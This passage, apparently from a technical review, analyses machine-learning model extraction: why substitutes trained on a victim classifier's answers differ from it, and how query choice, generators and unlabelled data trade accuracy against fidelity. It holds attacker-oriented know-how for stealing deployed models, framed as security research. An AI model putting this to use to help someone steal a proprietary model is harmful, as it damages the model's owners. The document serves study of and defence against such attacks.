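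KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the proof requires the reverse of the order used in standard training. It also requires the class of students to be convex, which is not true even of simple classifiers with a softmax output. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student be a weighted average of $k$ simple classifiers that share the same features. This adds an error term to the inequality that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

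If the student's model class contains the teacher, the best fit is the teacher itself. The misfit between them is then zero, and the student is no more accurate than the teacher. In this limiting case, the student copies all the teacher's errors.

Their guarantee also covers only the loss, and accuracy can move the other way. For example, with two classes and two inputs, the victim might assign probabilities of 0.10 and 0.51 to the correct class, and the substitute 0.40 and 0.49. The substitute's average cross-entropy is lower, at about 0.81 compared with 1.49, but it gets both inputs wrong, while the victim gets one right.

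In experiments with text, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained three larger versions of GPT-2 on the outputs of a small one. On all four data sets, larger students had greater misfit and lower loss on the true labels. Accuracy did not fall with size on three of the four. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although under the theorem it should be no larger, apart from the extra error term. The researchers attributed much of this discrepancy to the condition about the truth not being met, since even students trained on true labels could not fit the tasks perfectly.

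Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the conditions about convexity and about the truth. They averaged over the randomness in training both models, and obtained

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{student's error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{teacher's error}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{misfit}] + \varepsilon$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is zero when the student's output equals the average output of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The more closely a student matches this average rather than the quirks of its own teacher, the more certain its advantage.

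That result is of limited use to an attacker because it averages over many teachers that the same training process might have produced, while an attacker faces one particular victim. The only case in which Xu and colleagues could prove that $\varepsilon$ vanishes is a form of linear regression with a very large student and fewer training examples than input dimensions. There, the part of the predictions that all the teachers share becomes negligible compared with the part that varies randomly between them. The student does better because it learns less of predictions that are nearly all noise, and the guaranteed gain shrinks as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions. Xu and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that a larger student has the same effect for cross-entropy.

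In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) studied which of a teacher's mistakes a student can undo in ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights to keep the model from fitting random noise in its training labels. If the teacher's penalty was below the best value, the teacher has fit some of the noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can often filter some of it out. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never do better than the teacher, because the teacher's weights are already too small and a second penalty shrinks them further. A substitute of the same kind therefore can't be more accurate than a carefully tuned victim. A substitute whose penalty suits the task better, for example because it penalizes some features less than others, can still outperform even a well-tuned victim.

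### When the victim is the better model

When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, training their copy on the victim's answers instead of ImageNet's true labels raised top-five fidelity by about one point and top-five accuracy from 93.70% to 94.26%.

The gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict the mixed-label formula, because the formula assumes unlimited data and ImageNet has little more than a million images for 1,000 classes. The victim's answers may have helped by passing on what it had learned from Instagram, or because probabilities are easier to learn from than single labels, whichever model supplies them. Students also gain from teachers no better than themselves, which fits the second explanation, but the comparison can't separate the two.

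A second test compares teachers of different strength. Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions one averages, into a single network. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, so it can stand for a victim that the attacker could not train alone. In their experiment with film reviews, the student of a single network copied about 65% of its teacher's errors. The same calculation gives higher shares for the students of ensembles:

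| Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fidelity | Share of teacher's errors copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 65% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 74% |
| 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 77% |

As the teacher improved, its students became more accurate and also copied a larger share of its mistakes. Their accuracy could still rise because a better teacher makes fewer mistakes to copy and the students made fewer of their own.

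In the first row, the student of the single network was a point more accurate than its teacher, so copying the teacher more closely would have lowered its accuracy. The students of the ensembles were 0.7 and 1.0 points less accurate than their teachers, so closer copying could have raised theirs.

The table compares students of different teachers, so it doesn't show what happens when a student copies the same teacher more closely. Stanton and colleagues tested that on CIFAR-100, with an ensemble of three networks as the teacher. They enlarged the student's training set in steps, adding artificial images that the teacher had labelled. Fidelity rose with each step, and accuracy rose slightly too.

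The benefit has a limit. As the researchers enlarged the ensemble to twelve networks, the teacher kept improving and the student agreed with it more and more. But the student's own accuracy hardly improved beyond four networks, so the extra agreement after that point reflected a shift towards copying the teacher's errors rather than correcting them.

### When the two models are equals

Stanton and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a single network and the student has the same architecture. With few artificial images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added more, fidelity rose as before, but this time accuracy fell towards the teacher's level.

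This experiment used the same student, task and artificial images as the experiment with the ensemble. Changing only the teacher changed how closer copying affected accuracy. The two experiments are the clearest published evidence for the rule at the start of this section, though the changes in accuracy were small and each result comes from only three training runs.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared students' and teachers' probabilities on individual examples to find out why students deviate from their teachers and sometimes benefit. The differences were systematic. In the image experiments, when a teacher had little confidence in its answer, the student usually had even less. In many of the text experiments, when the teacher was very confident, the student was even more confident. This happened even when the student had the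 same architecture and could have matched the teacher exactly.

They trace the pattern to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. In linear regression, after training for a time $t$, a model has learned a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\mu t}$$

of a pattern with strength $\mu$. A student learns from what its teacher has already learned, so its fraction is the product of the teacher's fraction and its own. Suppose the teacher stops after learning 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one. A student that trains for the same time ends up with 81% of the strong pattern and only 25% of the weak one. The student therefore exaggerates the teacher's preference for strong patterns.

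Dropping the teacher's weak patterns helps the student if those patterns are mostly noise. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by giving 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images a wrong label. The teacher had little confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student was 72.7% accurate on test images, compared with 69.8% for the teacher. Dropping weak patterns does harm if they contain something useful. In another test, when the teacher had learned the labels of only half the training set, distillation lowered the student's accuracy.

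Their results across tasks are mixed, as this selection shows:

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on true labels | Student trained on teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Stronger teacher | 72.5% | 54.3% | 62.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Stronger teacher | 95.9% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Same architecture | 72.5% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
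| Film reviews (IMDB) | Same architecture | 90.4% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | Same architecture | 83.5% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

A much better teacher raised the student's accuracy by 8 points on pictures but barely changed it on film reviews. With an equal teacher, the student gained 2 points on one task and lost 1 on another. These figures compare training on a teacher's answers with training on the true labels. The table doesn't report how often student and teacher agreed, so it can't show whether more faithful students were more accurate.

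### When the substitute is the stronger model

The term weak-to-strong generalization comes from a 2023 paper of that name by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4 on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 avoided enough of GPT-2's mistakes to outperform it, but did worse than when it was trained on true labels. Charikar and colleagues note that the stronger models in these experiments improved more on their supervisors when their answers differed more from their supervisors' answers.

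Burns and colleagues also lowered the student's agreement with its weak supervisor, and raised its accuracy, by giving the supervisor's label a weight $\beta$ and the student's own current answer a weight $1-\beta$. This resembles the mixed-label objective, except that the student's answer replaces the true label.

The earlier example, in which the victim gives the correct class A a probability of 0.3, shows the risk in this. If the substitute already predicts A, its target for A is $0.3\beta + (1-\beta)$, which stays above one half as long as $\beta$ is below about 0.71, and the substitute corrects the error. If it already predicts B, its target for A is only $0.3\beta$, and it copies the error whatever the value of $\beta$. The method reinforces the substitute's existing predictions, so it improves accuracy only when they are right more often than the victim's.

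Under the conditions of Charikar and colleagues' regression theorem, disagreeing with the supervisor always moves the student towards the truth. They caution that this is not assured in classification, where it may matter whether the supervisor's errors are random or follow a pattern.

### How far this carries over to extraction

Of these experiments, only the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues set out to steal a model. Distillation and extraction usually train the student on different kinds of images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained their students on the same images as the teachers, and teachers make few mistakes on their own training images. Their CIFAR-100 teacher gave the true label for 99.97% of its training images but only 72.5% of test images. Its student therefore received nearly perfect labels, whereas an attacker who sent the teacher new images would receive a wrong label more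 than a quarter of the time.

This probably explains part of why some students outperform their teachers, and it suggests that substitutes will outperform their victims less often. Stanton and colleagues provide some support. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teacher ensembles on one half, and compared students that learned from the ensembles' answers on each half. Students trained on the same images as their teachers were more accurate but less faithful than students trained on new images.

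The rule about which model is better does carry over, because it follows from the definitions. An attacker with a modest set of labelled examples can estimate both models' accuracies and see which case applies. An attacker who copies a service built on far more data than they could collect is normally in the first case, where accuracy and fidelity improve together.

The other case is likely when someone starts from a strong pretrained model and copies a weak or narrow victim, such as an old spam filter. The substitute may then correct many of the filter's errors without any extra effort. That suits a thief, but a spammer who wants to know what the filter lets through would be better off with a less capable substitute that could learn the filter's mistakes.

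## Why do substitutes trained on the victim's answers stop short of faithful copies?

A substitute with the same architecture as its victim could match it exactly, because it could have the same parameters. Training on the victim's answers seldom finds those parameters or equivalent ones. Researchers have proposed four reasons. Training involves random choices that the attacker cannot repeat. Many different models fit the answers to a limited number of queries. Gradient descent can fail to fit even the answers the attacker has collected. And some networks compute functions that standard training could not learn in a practical amount of time.

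### Randomness in training

Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew everything else about the victim's training would still have to reproduce all of its randomness to obtain a functionally equivalent copy. A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in a random order. Even if both are fixed, a graphics processor (GPU) may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes how they round.

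They tested the effect on Fashion-MNIST, the set of small clothing photographs used for the 93.4% and 60.2% fidelity scores mentioned earlier. The victim was about 90% accurate. The researchers trained substitutes on its answers, using either the victim's random seeds or different ones, and repeated each run ten times. They then measured the substitutes' agreement with the victim on test images, on adversarial examples made with the victim, and on random pixels.

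| What stayed the same | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Fixing the seeds hardly changed agreement on test images. Agreement was slightly lower with one seed fixed than with none, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due to chance. Fixing both seeds raised agreement by 6.5 points on adversarial examples and 5.5 on random pixels, but the models still disagreed on a quarter to a third of those inputs.

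It is unclear which models these figures compare. The main text describes them as agreement among the ten copies from each setting, but the table's caption and an appendix describe them as agreement between the copies and the victim. If the comparison is with the victim, the GPU alone cannot explain the 6.3% disagreement in the first row. The copies were trained on the victim's answers and the victim was presumably trained on the true labels, so they would differ even without randomness in training.

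If the comparison is among copies, the figures do isolate randomness, but they don't limit fidelity to 93.4%. Where two copies disagree, at most one of them can match the victim. Two copies that agree on a share $a$ of inputs therefore have an average fidelity of at most

$$\frac{1+a}{2}$$

For $a = 93.4\%$ this is 96.7%, and one of the two copies could match the victim everywhere.

Jagielski and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4%. That figure cannot be a general limit, because it comes from one data set and one training method. Their own house-number substitute reached 97.61%, and the digit-reading networks of Stanton and colleagues passed 99%. The narrower claim, that ordinary training will not produce an identical model, is better supported, since a single disagreement is enough to establish it.

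A copy can also agree with a 90%-accurate victim on 93.4% of inputs and still miss many of the victim's mistakes. If the 93.4% does measure agreement with the victim, and the copy is also 90% accurate, the copy repeats between 34% and 67% of the victim's errors.

The disagreements fall mostly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues trained 90 models in this experiment and ranked the test images by how typical each was of its class. On the two rankings that worked best, nearly all 90 models gave the same label to images in the more typical half. The victim is also more likely to be wrong on unusual images, so randomness probably reduces fidelity most on the images where an attacker doing reconnaissance has the most to learn.

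### Too few constraints from the queries

Different training runs can end in different models only if more than one model fits the victim's answers. Jagielski and colleagues constructed an extreme case. Their network returns zero unless $k$ chosen features all fall within narrow ranges, which together form a small box in the input space. If each feature can take $p$ values, the box has $p^k$ possible positions, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. With three features of 256 values each, the attacker may need nearly 17 million queries to find the box. The network needs only $3k$ units in its first layer, and the result holds for any attack that uses only inputs and outputs.

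A copy that always returned zero would agree with this victim on all but one in 17 million evenly spread inputs. The construction therefore places almost no limit on fidelity, even though it shows that functional equivalence can be infeasible.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji looked for the same freedom in ordinary classifiers, in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They made variants of each stolen census classifier by randomly switching off units (dropout), then compared the variants using two measures. Let $h_0$ be the reference substitute, $S$ the set of variants, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the test inputs. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two models disagree and 0 otherwise.

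$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{h\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the share of people for whom the single most deviant variant gives a different answer, and ambiguity is the share for whom at least one variant does.

For substitutes from the Knockoff Nets attack, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three census tasks. Ambiguity ranged from 20% to 100% across both attacks. The next table gives the results with at most 3% of units switched off.

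| Census task | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person earn over $50,000? | 8–10% | 20–74% |
| Is the person employed? | 3.8–5% | 28–65% |
| Is the person still at last year's address? | close to 0% | 40–100% |

In the last row, each variant changed the answer for almost nobody, yet at the upper end every person got a different answer from at least one variant. This can happen because each set had 5,000 variants. If each variant changed the answer for a different 1 in 5,000 people, together they would change everyone's. With $M$ variants, ambiguity can range from the discrepancy to $M$ times the discrepancy, so discrepancy is the better guide to a single stolen copy.

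The pattern was similar outside census data. On chest X-rays, fidelity was about 96% under both attacks and discrepancy stayed below 4.4%, but ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70% as the researchers switched off more units.

Baltz and colleagues ran each attack once per data set and then altered the resulting substitute to make these variants, so the variants are not independent thefts. A thief who started again, with new random weights and perhaps new queries, could end up with a model that differs more, which is why the researchers consider their estimates conservative.

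The method may also overstate how much the queries leave undetermined. Removing units from a substitute may make it fit the victim's answers worse, in which case those answers are evidence for the intact substitute over the altered one. On the income task, one attack's fidelity fell visibly as dropout increased. The experiment shows that many models with similar fidelity lie close to a stolen one, but researchers would have to repeat the theft to find out how many of them a thief might obtain.

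How much a substitute can learn from the victim's answers also depends on the victim. As shown earlier, the students that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained on photographs in 200 classes were barely more faithful than a control. Their teacher was right on 99.98% of its training images, and its answers to those images were so close to the true labels that they carried little information about the teacher.

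When the researchers trained the teacher on distorted images instead, its training accuracy fell to 84%, and its students became much more faithful than the control. Their agreement with the teacher's wrong answers was about 12 percentage points higher than the best control's, compared with about 0.2 points higher for students of the original teacher. Agreement with its right answers rose far less.

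Mason-Williams and colleagues found this imbalance wherever students learned a substantial amount from their teachers. They treat it as a safety concern, but it is what an attacker seeking fidelity wants. Some imbalance is expected, because a competent control already agrees with most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves little room for improvement there.

### When optimization fails

More answers from the victim narrow down the possible substitutes only if training can fit those answers. Stanton and colleagues found that it often can't. Their students failed to match the teacher even when they had the same architecture, and enlarging a student trained to copy an ensemble had very little effect, so size was not the main problem. They saw similar results with a different type of network, on ImageNet, and on film reviews.

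Their simplest test used a small image classifier, a ResNet-20, as both teacher and student on CIFAR-100. They replaced one component that can make networks with identical weights give different answers, so a student with the teacher's weights was certain to match it. After 300 passes through the training images, the student agreed with the teacher on only 78.95% of them. After 5,000 passes, ten times the upper end of normal practice, agreement was 83.3%. The last 4,000 passes added only about two points. Adam, another common training algorithm, did worse.

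The researchers then gave the student a head start. They set its initial weights to a mixture of the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ and random weights $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a different solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375 and above, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Gradient descent could reach the teacher's solution, but only when it started nearby. An attacker can't start there, because making the mixture requires the weights they are trying to steal.

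An attacker could more realistically know the victim's *initial* weights, for example by guessing the random seed, but this doesn't seem to help. Over ten runs, students that started from the teacher's initial weights agreed with the teacher on 77.10% of test images, compared with 77.17% for students with random starting weights. The Fashion-MNIST experiment showed no benefit on test images either, and the students of Mason-Williams and colleagues were barely faithful even though they shared their teacher's initial weights. None of these experiments covers a victim adapted from a public pretrained model. Such a victim's final weights may be much closer to its starting point, which the attacker can download.

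Stanton and colleagues call optimization a root cause of low fidelity. Their evidence is strong for the ResNet-20, but for the larger ResNet-56, fidelity also seems to suffer because the teacher's answers on the training images don't determine its behaviour on other images. When the training images were varied only by flipping and cropping, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on those images. On test images, the best of these students agreed with a five-network teacher only 84.5% of the time.

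Adding harder examples made the teacher difficult to match even on the training images. When the researchers also rotated the images, turned them upside down and changed their colours, a student with a single-network teacher matched it on only 60% of the training images. Yet this treatment produced better agreement on test images than others that the students had fitted more closely. The extra examples ruled out more wrong models but made the right one harder to find. With the five-network teacher, no treatment raised agreement on test images above about 86%.

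### Functions that training cannot learn

Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* that training fails almost completely for some victims. These victims are networks with many layers and random weights, where each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input.

Each layer of such a network makes similar inputs less alike. The cosine of the angle between two inputs measures their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation. If two inputs enter a layer with cosine $c$, the expected cosine of the layer's outputs is

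$$\mu(c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$$

In a very wide network, the cosine similarity of two inputs drops from 0.9 to about 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 over five layers. Each further layer reduces it by a little over a third. After enough layers, the network's label for one input is almost no help in predicting its label for a similar one.

This defeats a broad family of methods called statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over labelled examples, each known only to within some tolerance. (The "queries" are requests for these averages, not queries to a victim.) Researchers usually count gradient descent among these algorithms because it adjusts a network using an average over many examples. With a deep random network, the averages are all close to zero whatever the weights are, so the algorithms can't distinguish one victim from another. Das and colleagues proved that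 the number of averages needed to beat guessing by a fixed margin grows exponentially with depth. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) derives a similar bound, in which the correlations again shrink exponentially with depth.

Das and colleagues also tried training students to imitate random teacher networks of 2 to 20 layers. They gave each student 10 million labelled examples and the teacher's exact layout. The students were nearly perfect on shallow teachers but no better than chance on deep ones, and making the students wider or deeper didn't help. The same happened with ReLU units, for which the researchers had only a conjecture.

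Jagielski and colleagues infer that most learning-based extraction has the same problem, unless the attacker can assume something that sets the victim apart from a random network. For real victims, the attacker can assume that someone trained the model to do a task, usually by gradient descent, so gradient descent can learn a function that does the task well. If a victim and an independently trained model are each right 95% of the time, they agree on at least 90% of inputs. With a deep random network, an efficient statistical-query learner can barely exceed 50% agreement. A similar theorem might still hold for the victim's mistakes, which could follow a pattern too irregular to learn, but Das and colleagues did not study trained networks.

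It is also not always true that gradient descent learns only from averages. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that this depends on the number of examples in each training step, $b$, and the precision of the gradient, $\rho$. With large batches and coarse rounding, gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. But when

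$$b\rho < \tfrac18$$

it can imitate any method that learns from individual examples. At a precision of $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, this covers batches of fewer than 128 examples. The proof uses networks built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training escapes the limit. It does show that the theorem about random networks can't rule out every attack that uses gradient descent. Equation-solving attacks, which examine individual answers, are outside the theorem altogether.

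Confirming that a copy is perfect is a separate difficulty. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with the weights of both, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses a network that returns zero unless some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. Deciding whether this network differs from one that always returns zero requires finding out whether such a combination exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

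### Why an accuracy seeker loses little

As the previous section showed, a substitute can disagree with its victim and still be equally accurate. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, a copy that was 90% accurate and disagreed with its victim on 6.6% of test images would have been as accurate as the victim.

This is why randomness and loose constraints matter much less to a thief who only wants accuracy. They change which mistakes a substitute makes, but not necessarily how many. The hardness theorem also matters little to such a thief, because a victim that performs well is evidence that the task is learnable.

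One of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks on the classifier trained on Instagram images shows that a copy can succeed without being faithful. They used a tenth of ImageNet as queries and let the substitute learn from the remaining images without labels. The substitute's top-five accuracy was 86.17%, compared with 85.10% for the same network trained on true labels. The attack succeeded by the researchers' own criterion, although the substitute's top-five fidelity was only 88.16%.

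A victim's answers can help most when the attacker has few examples. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on a tenth of their teacher's CIFAR-100 training images. The students were 35.4% accurate when trained on the true labels and 60.8% accurate when trained on the teacher's probabilities. A network of the same kind trained on all the images was 74.4% accurate. If the teacher was roughly that accurate, the students' fidelity was at most about 86%.

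The content of the teacher's answers seems to have produced this gain, because accuracy rose by only 0.4 points when Lanzillotta and colleagues instead took the true labels and spread some probability evenly over the other classes. Mason-Williams and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion with students that had the teacher's full training set. In their experiment with distorted photographs, the most accurate model was trained with half the weight on the true labels and half on equal probabilities for every class. It scored 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best student trained on the teacher's answers, although it disagreed with the teacher on 24% of test images and that student disagreed on only 15.4%. The amount of data may explain much of the difference between the two studies, since the gain from the teacher's answers in Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiment was also small,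 at 2.1 points, when the student had all the images.

A copy may still lack properties of the victim that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model's score should not by itself count as evidence of successful distillation, because the student can keep the score and lose other properties, such as robustness, privacy, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A thief who plans to sell the copy might care about all of these and would have to test for them separately.

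## Which queries and training choices favour accuracy, and which favour fidelity?

An attacker who wants accuracy should avoid copying the victim's mistakes, while one who wants fidelity should copy them. Other improvements, such as more queries or longer training, usually raise both accuracy and fidelity until the substitute is nearly as good as the victim. Most of the choices below force a trade-off only after that point.

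### Queries near the victim's boundary

In the earlier example with a single threshold, the true threshold is 0, the victim's is 0.1, and the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. If the attacker spaces 20 queries evenly across that range, they are about 0.1 apart, so the answers locate the victim's threshold to within about 0.1. If the attacker instead spaces the 20 queries evenly between −0.1 and 0.3, the answers locate it to within about 0.02. But a quarter of those answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the answers to ordinary inputs.

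The extra precision helps fidelity more than accuracy. If the wide search leaves the substitute's threshold somewhere between 0.05 and 0.15, its fidelity is between 97.5% and 100% and its accuracy is between 92.5% and 97.5%. The narrow search would bring fidelity closer to 100%. It would also make accuracy more predictable, but wouldn't raise it on average, because the accuracy range is centred on the victim's own 95%.

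Something similar probably holds for images. Jagielski and colleagues found near-total agreement about typical clothing photographs under two rankings, one of which used distance to the decision boundary, meaning how much one must alter a photograph before its classification changes. A photograph far from the boundary gets a label that almost any competent model would give, so the attacker learns about the task but little about this particular victim. Unusual photographs near the boundary should reveal more about the victim, including its mistakes. This is an inference from where the copies disagreed. The researchers did not test it by training one substitute on typical images and another on unusual ones.

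### The victim's training data or fresh data

Stanton and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the choice of inputs affects accuracy and fidelity. They trained teachers on only half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students trained on that same half were more accurate but less faithful to their teachers than students trained on the half the teachers had not seen.

The students trained on the unseen half also gave probabilities closer to their actual success rate. Students trained on both halves combined the advantages of the other two groups, though they had twice as many images.

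This is probably because a teacher labels its own training images almost perfectly, so those labels reveal few of its mistakes. In statistical terms, Stanton and colleagues say, the teacher's labels on reused images are not a fair sample of its labels on new ones.

Fresh data did not make the students faithful, however. The best agreement in this experiment was only about 85%.

Most attackers don't have the victim's training data, so they query with fresh inputs, which favours fidelity. In the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues on the house-number and CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, the attacker had the victim's training images without their labels, and presumably received very few wrong answers from the victim.

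### Altered, artificial and unrelated images

An attacker with few images can alter them to get more. In Stanton and colleagues' comparison, MixUp gave the highest fidelity. It blends two images and trains the student on the teacher's answer to the blend. This produced the 86% agreement mentioned earlier, compared with 84.5% for flipping and cropping alone. In both cases the researchers also softened the probabilities, as explained below.

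But the most accurate students came from MixUp without the extra softening and from adding images made by a generative network. So the best treatment for fidelity was not the best for accuracy, although the differences were small and each result is an average of only three runs.

The difference between accuracy and fidelity was clearer when the researchers repeated the test with another type of network. Students trained with a combination of rotations, upside-down images and colour changes were the least accurate, below even those trained with flips and crops alone, but they agreed with the teacher almost as often as the students with the highest agreement. The teacher had never trained on upside-down photographs, so its answers to them may have reflected more of its own peculiarities and less about the task.

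Very unusual inputs can also lower both accuracy and fidelity. Stanton and colleagues found this in separate tests when they replaced about a fifth of the images with random pixels and when they added photographs of house numbers, which are unrelated to the CIFAR-100 classes. They measured both scores on ordinary test images, though. An attacker who wanted the copy to agree with the victim on random pixels would presumably have to query with random pixels, so queries for fidelity should resemble the inputs on which the attacker wants agreement.

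### Generators that seek disagreement

An attacker with no suitable images can train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. In data-free extraction, the generator learns to make inputs on which the substitute and the victim disagree, while the substitute learns to match the victim's answers to those inputs. As the substitute improves, the generator has to find new inputs on which the two disagree.

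Training the generator directly requires knowing how the victim's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Prediction services don't provide this, so two early attacks, MAZE and DFME, estimated it with many extra queries. Later methods train several substitutes and train the generator to produce inputs on which the substitutes disagree. The victim's label for such an input is certain to correct at least one substitute, because two different labels can't both match it.

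*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows that this process is unstable. Each update to the generator changes the kind of image it produces, which makes the substitute's accuracy on real images swing up and down. In one attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, an attacker who stopped after 7.4 million queries would have had a substitute that was 51.43% accurate, compared with 74.10% after 8.8 million.

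To remedy this, Nguyen and colleagues train the generator in two loops. The outer loop learns features shared by useful images throughout the attack, and the inner loop adapts the generator to the current substitutes for a few steps. They also retrain the substitutes on some earlier images to prevent forgetting. They report steadier accuracy, up to 10.3% higher than that of the best earlier method.

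Seeking disagreement between the substitute and the victim can improve accuracy as well as fidelity. Substitutes in these attacks usually start out far less accurate than their victims, so copying the victim more closely also makes them more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues designed their attack for theft and judged it by accuracy on the victim's test set, even though each disagreement it seeks is a failure of fidelity and many of the generated images have no true label.

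### Unlabelled data and prior knowledge

A substitute can also learn from images that the attacker never sends to the victim. Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways. In their attack on the classifier trained on Instagram images, they added a rotation loss, which meant turning each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and training the substitute to recognise the rotation as well as the class. Learning to recognise rotation needs no labels, but it does require some knowledge of the objects in the images, such as what a dog looks like the right way up.

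With a tenth of ImageNet as queries, the best substitute's first choice was the right label 64.5% of the time. The baseline trained on true labels scored 62.5% with the rotation loss and 61.2% without it, so the rotation loss added 1.3 points to the baseline and the victim's answers added another 2.0. The benefit of the rotation loss depended on the network, and for a smaller substitute trained on the victim's answers, it raised top-five accuracy by only 0.05 points.

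MixMatch, the method used on house numbers and CIFAR-10, trains the substitute on labels that the substitute itself predicts for unlabelled images. It also trains the substitute to give consistent predictions for altered versions of the same image. In effect, it assumes that similar-looking images belong to the same class. This assumption greatly reduces the number of queries needed, and MixMatch did better with 250 queries than ordinary supervised training did with 4,000.

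Both methods add knowledge about the task rather than the victim. If the victim would misclassify an unlabelled photograph of a cat that looks much like other cats, the substitute will probably still classify it correctly. In principle, unlabelled data therefore favours accuracy over fidelity. The published results don't show this, because the victims were still more accurate than the substitutes and MixMatch raised accuracy and fidelity by similar amounts. The effect would matter more for a substitute that was already as accurate as its victim.

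Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that the attacker's own data matters more to accuracy than the choice of queries. They gave attackers different shares of the victim's training images, without labels, and let them add queries from other sources. Their CIFAR-10 victim was 95.54% accurate. An attacker with a tenth of its training images and no other queries built a substitute that was 79.21% accurate. With half of the images, the substitute reached 92.09%. Adding images from other sources helped attackers who had almost no task data, but raised the success rate of an attacker with half the training images by at most 1.4%.

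They explain the result with a victim whose decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. The attacker cares only about the middle section. If the line continues unchanged on both sides, the attacker can find its slope with a couple of queries anywhere, so inputs from outside the task are as useful as any others. The attacker must estimate five numbers instead of one if the boundary bends once on each side, and nine if it bends twice. Once the boundary bends, queries in the outer sections give no information about the middle.

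To test this on real classifiers, Shafran and colleagues built victims that gave false but consistent answers when their confidence was low, usually on inputs unrelated to the task. Extra queries then helped the attacker much less, and sometimes left the attacker worse off than using the task data alone. The effect was weaker for some language queries because they resembled the task's own sentences too closely for the victim to distinguish them.

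By contrast, an attacker who wants functional equivalence has to reproduce the bends in the outer sections, because they are part of the victim's behaviour. The attacker therefore needs queries there, even if they reveal nothing about the task. Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy and set high-fidelity attacks aside because those attacks need far more queries.

A large number of queries can also remove the financial motive for theft. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a labelling service would charge about $2,400 to label CIFAR-10. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012, whereas an attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per query. These prices matter less for reconnaissance, because the attacker wants the victim's own answers, which a labelling service can't supply.

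### What the substitute learns from each answer

Attackers who have true labels can mix them with the victim's outputs, which makes the substitute less likely to copy the victim's errors, as shown earlier. Attackers who rely on the victim for labels may receive anything from a single label to a full set of probabilities for each query.

Training a substitute on the victim's full probabilities rather than its top labels sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. Shafran and colleagues trained substitutes on true labels, on the victim's top labels and on its full probabilities. The substitutes learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy each time. They conclude that the victim serves only as a labelling service.

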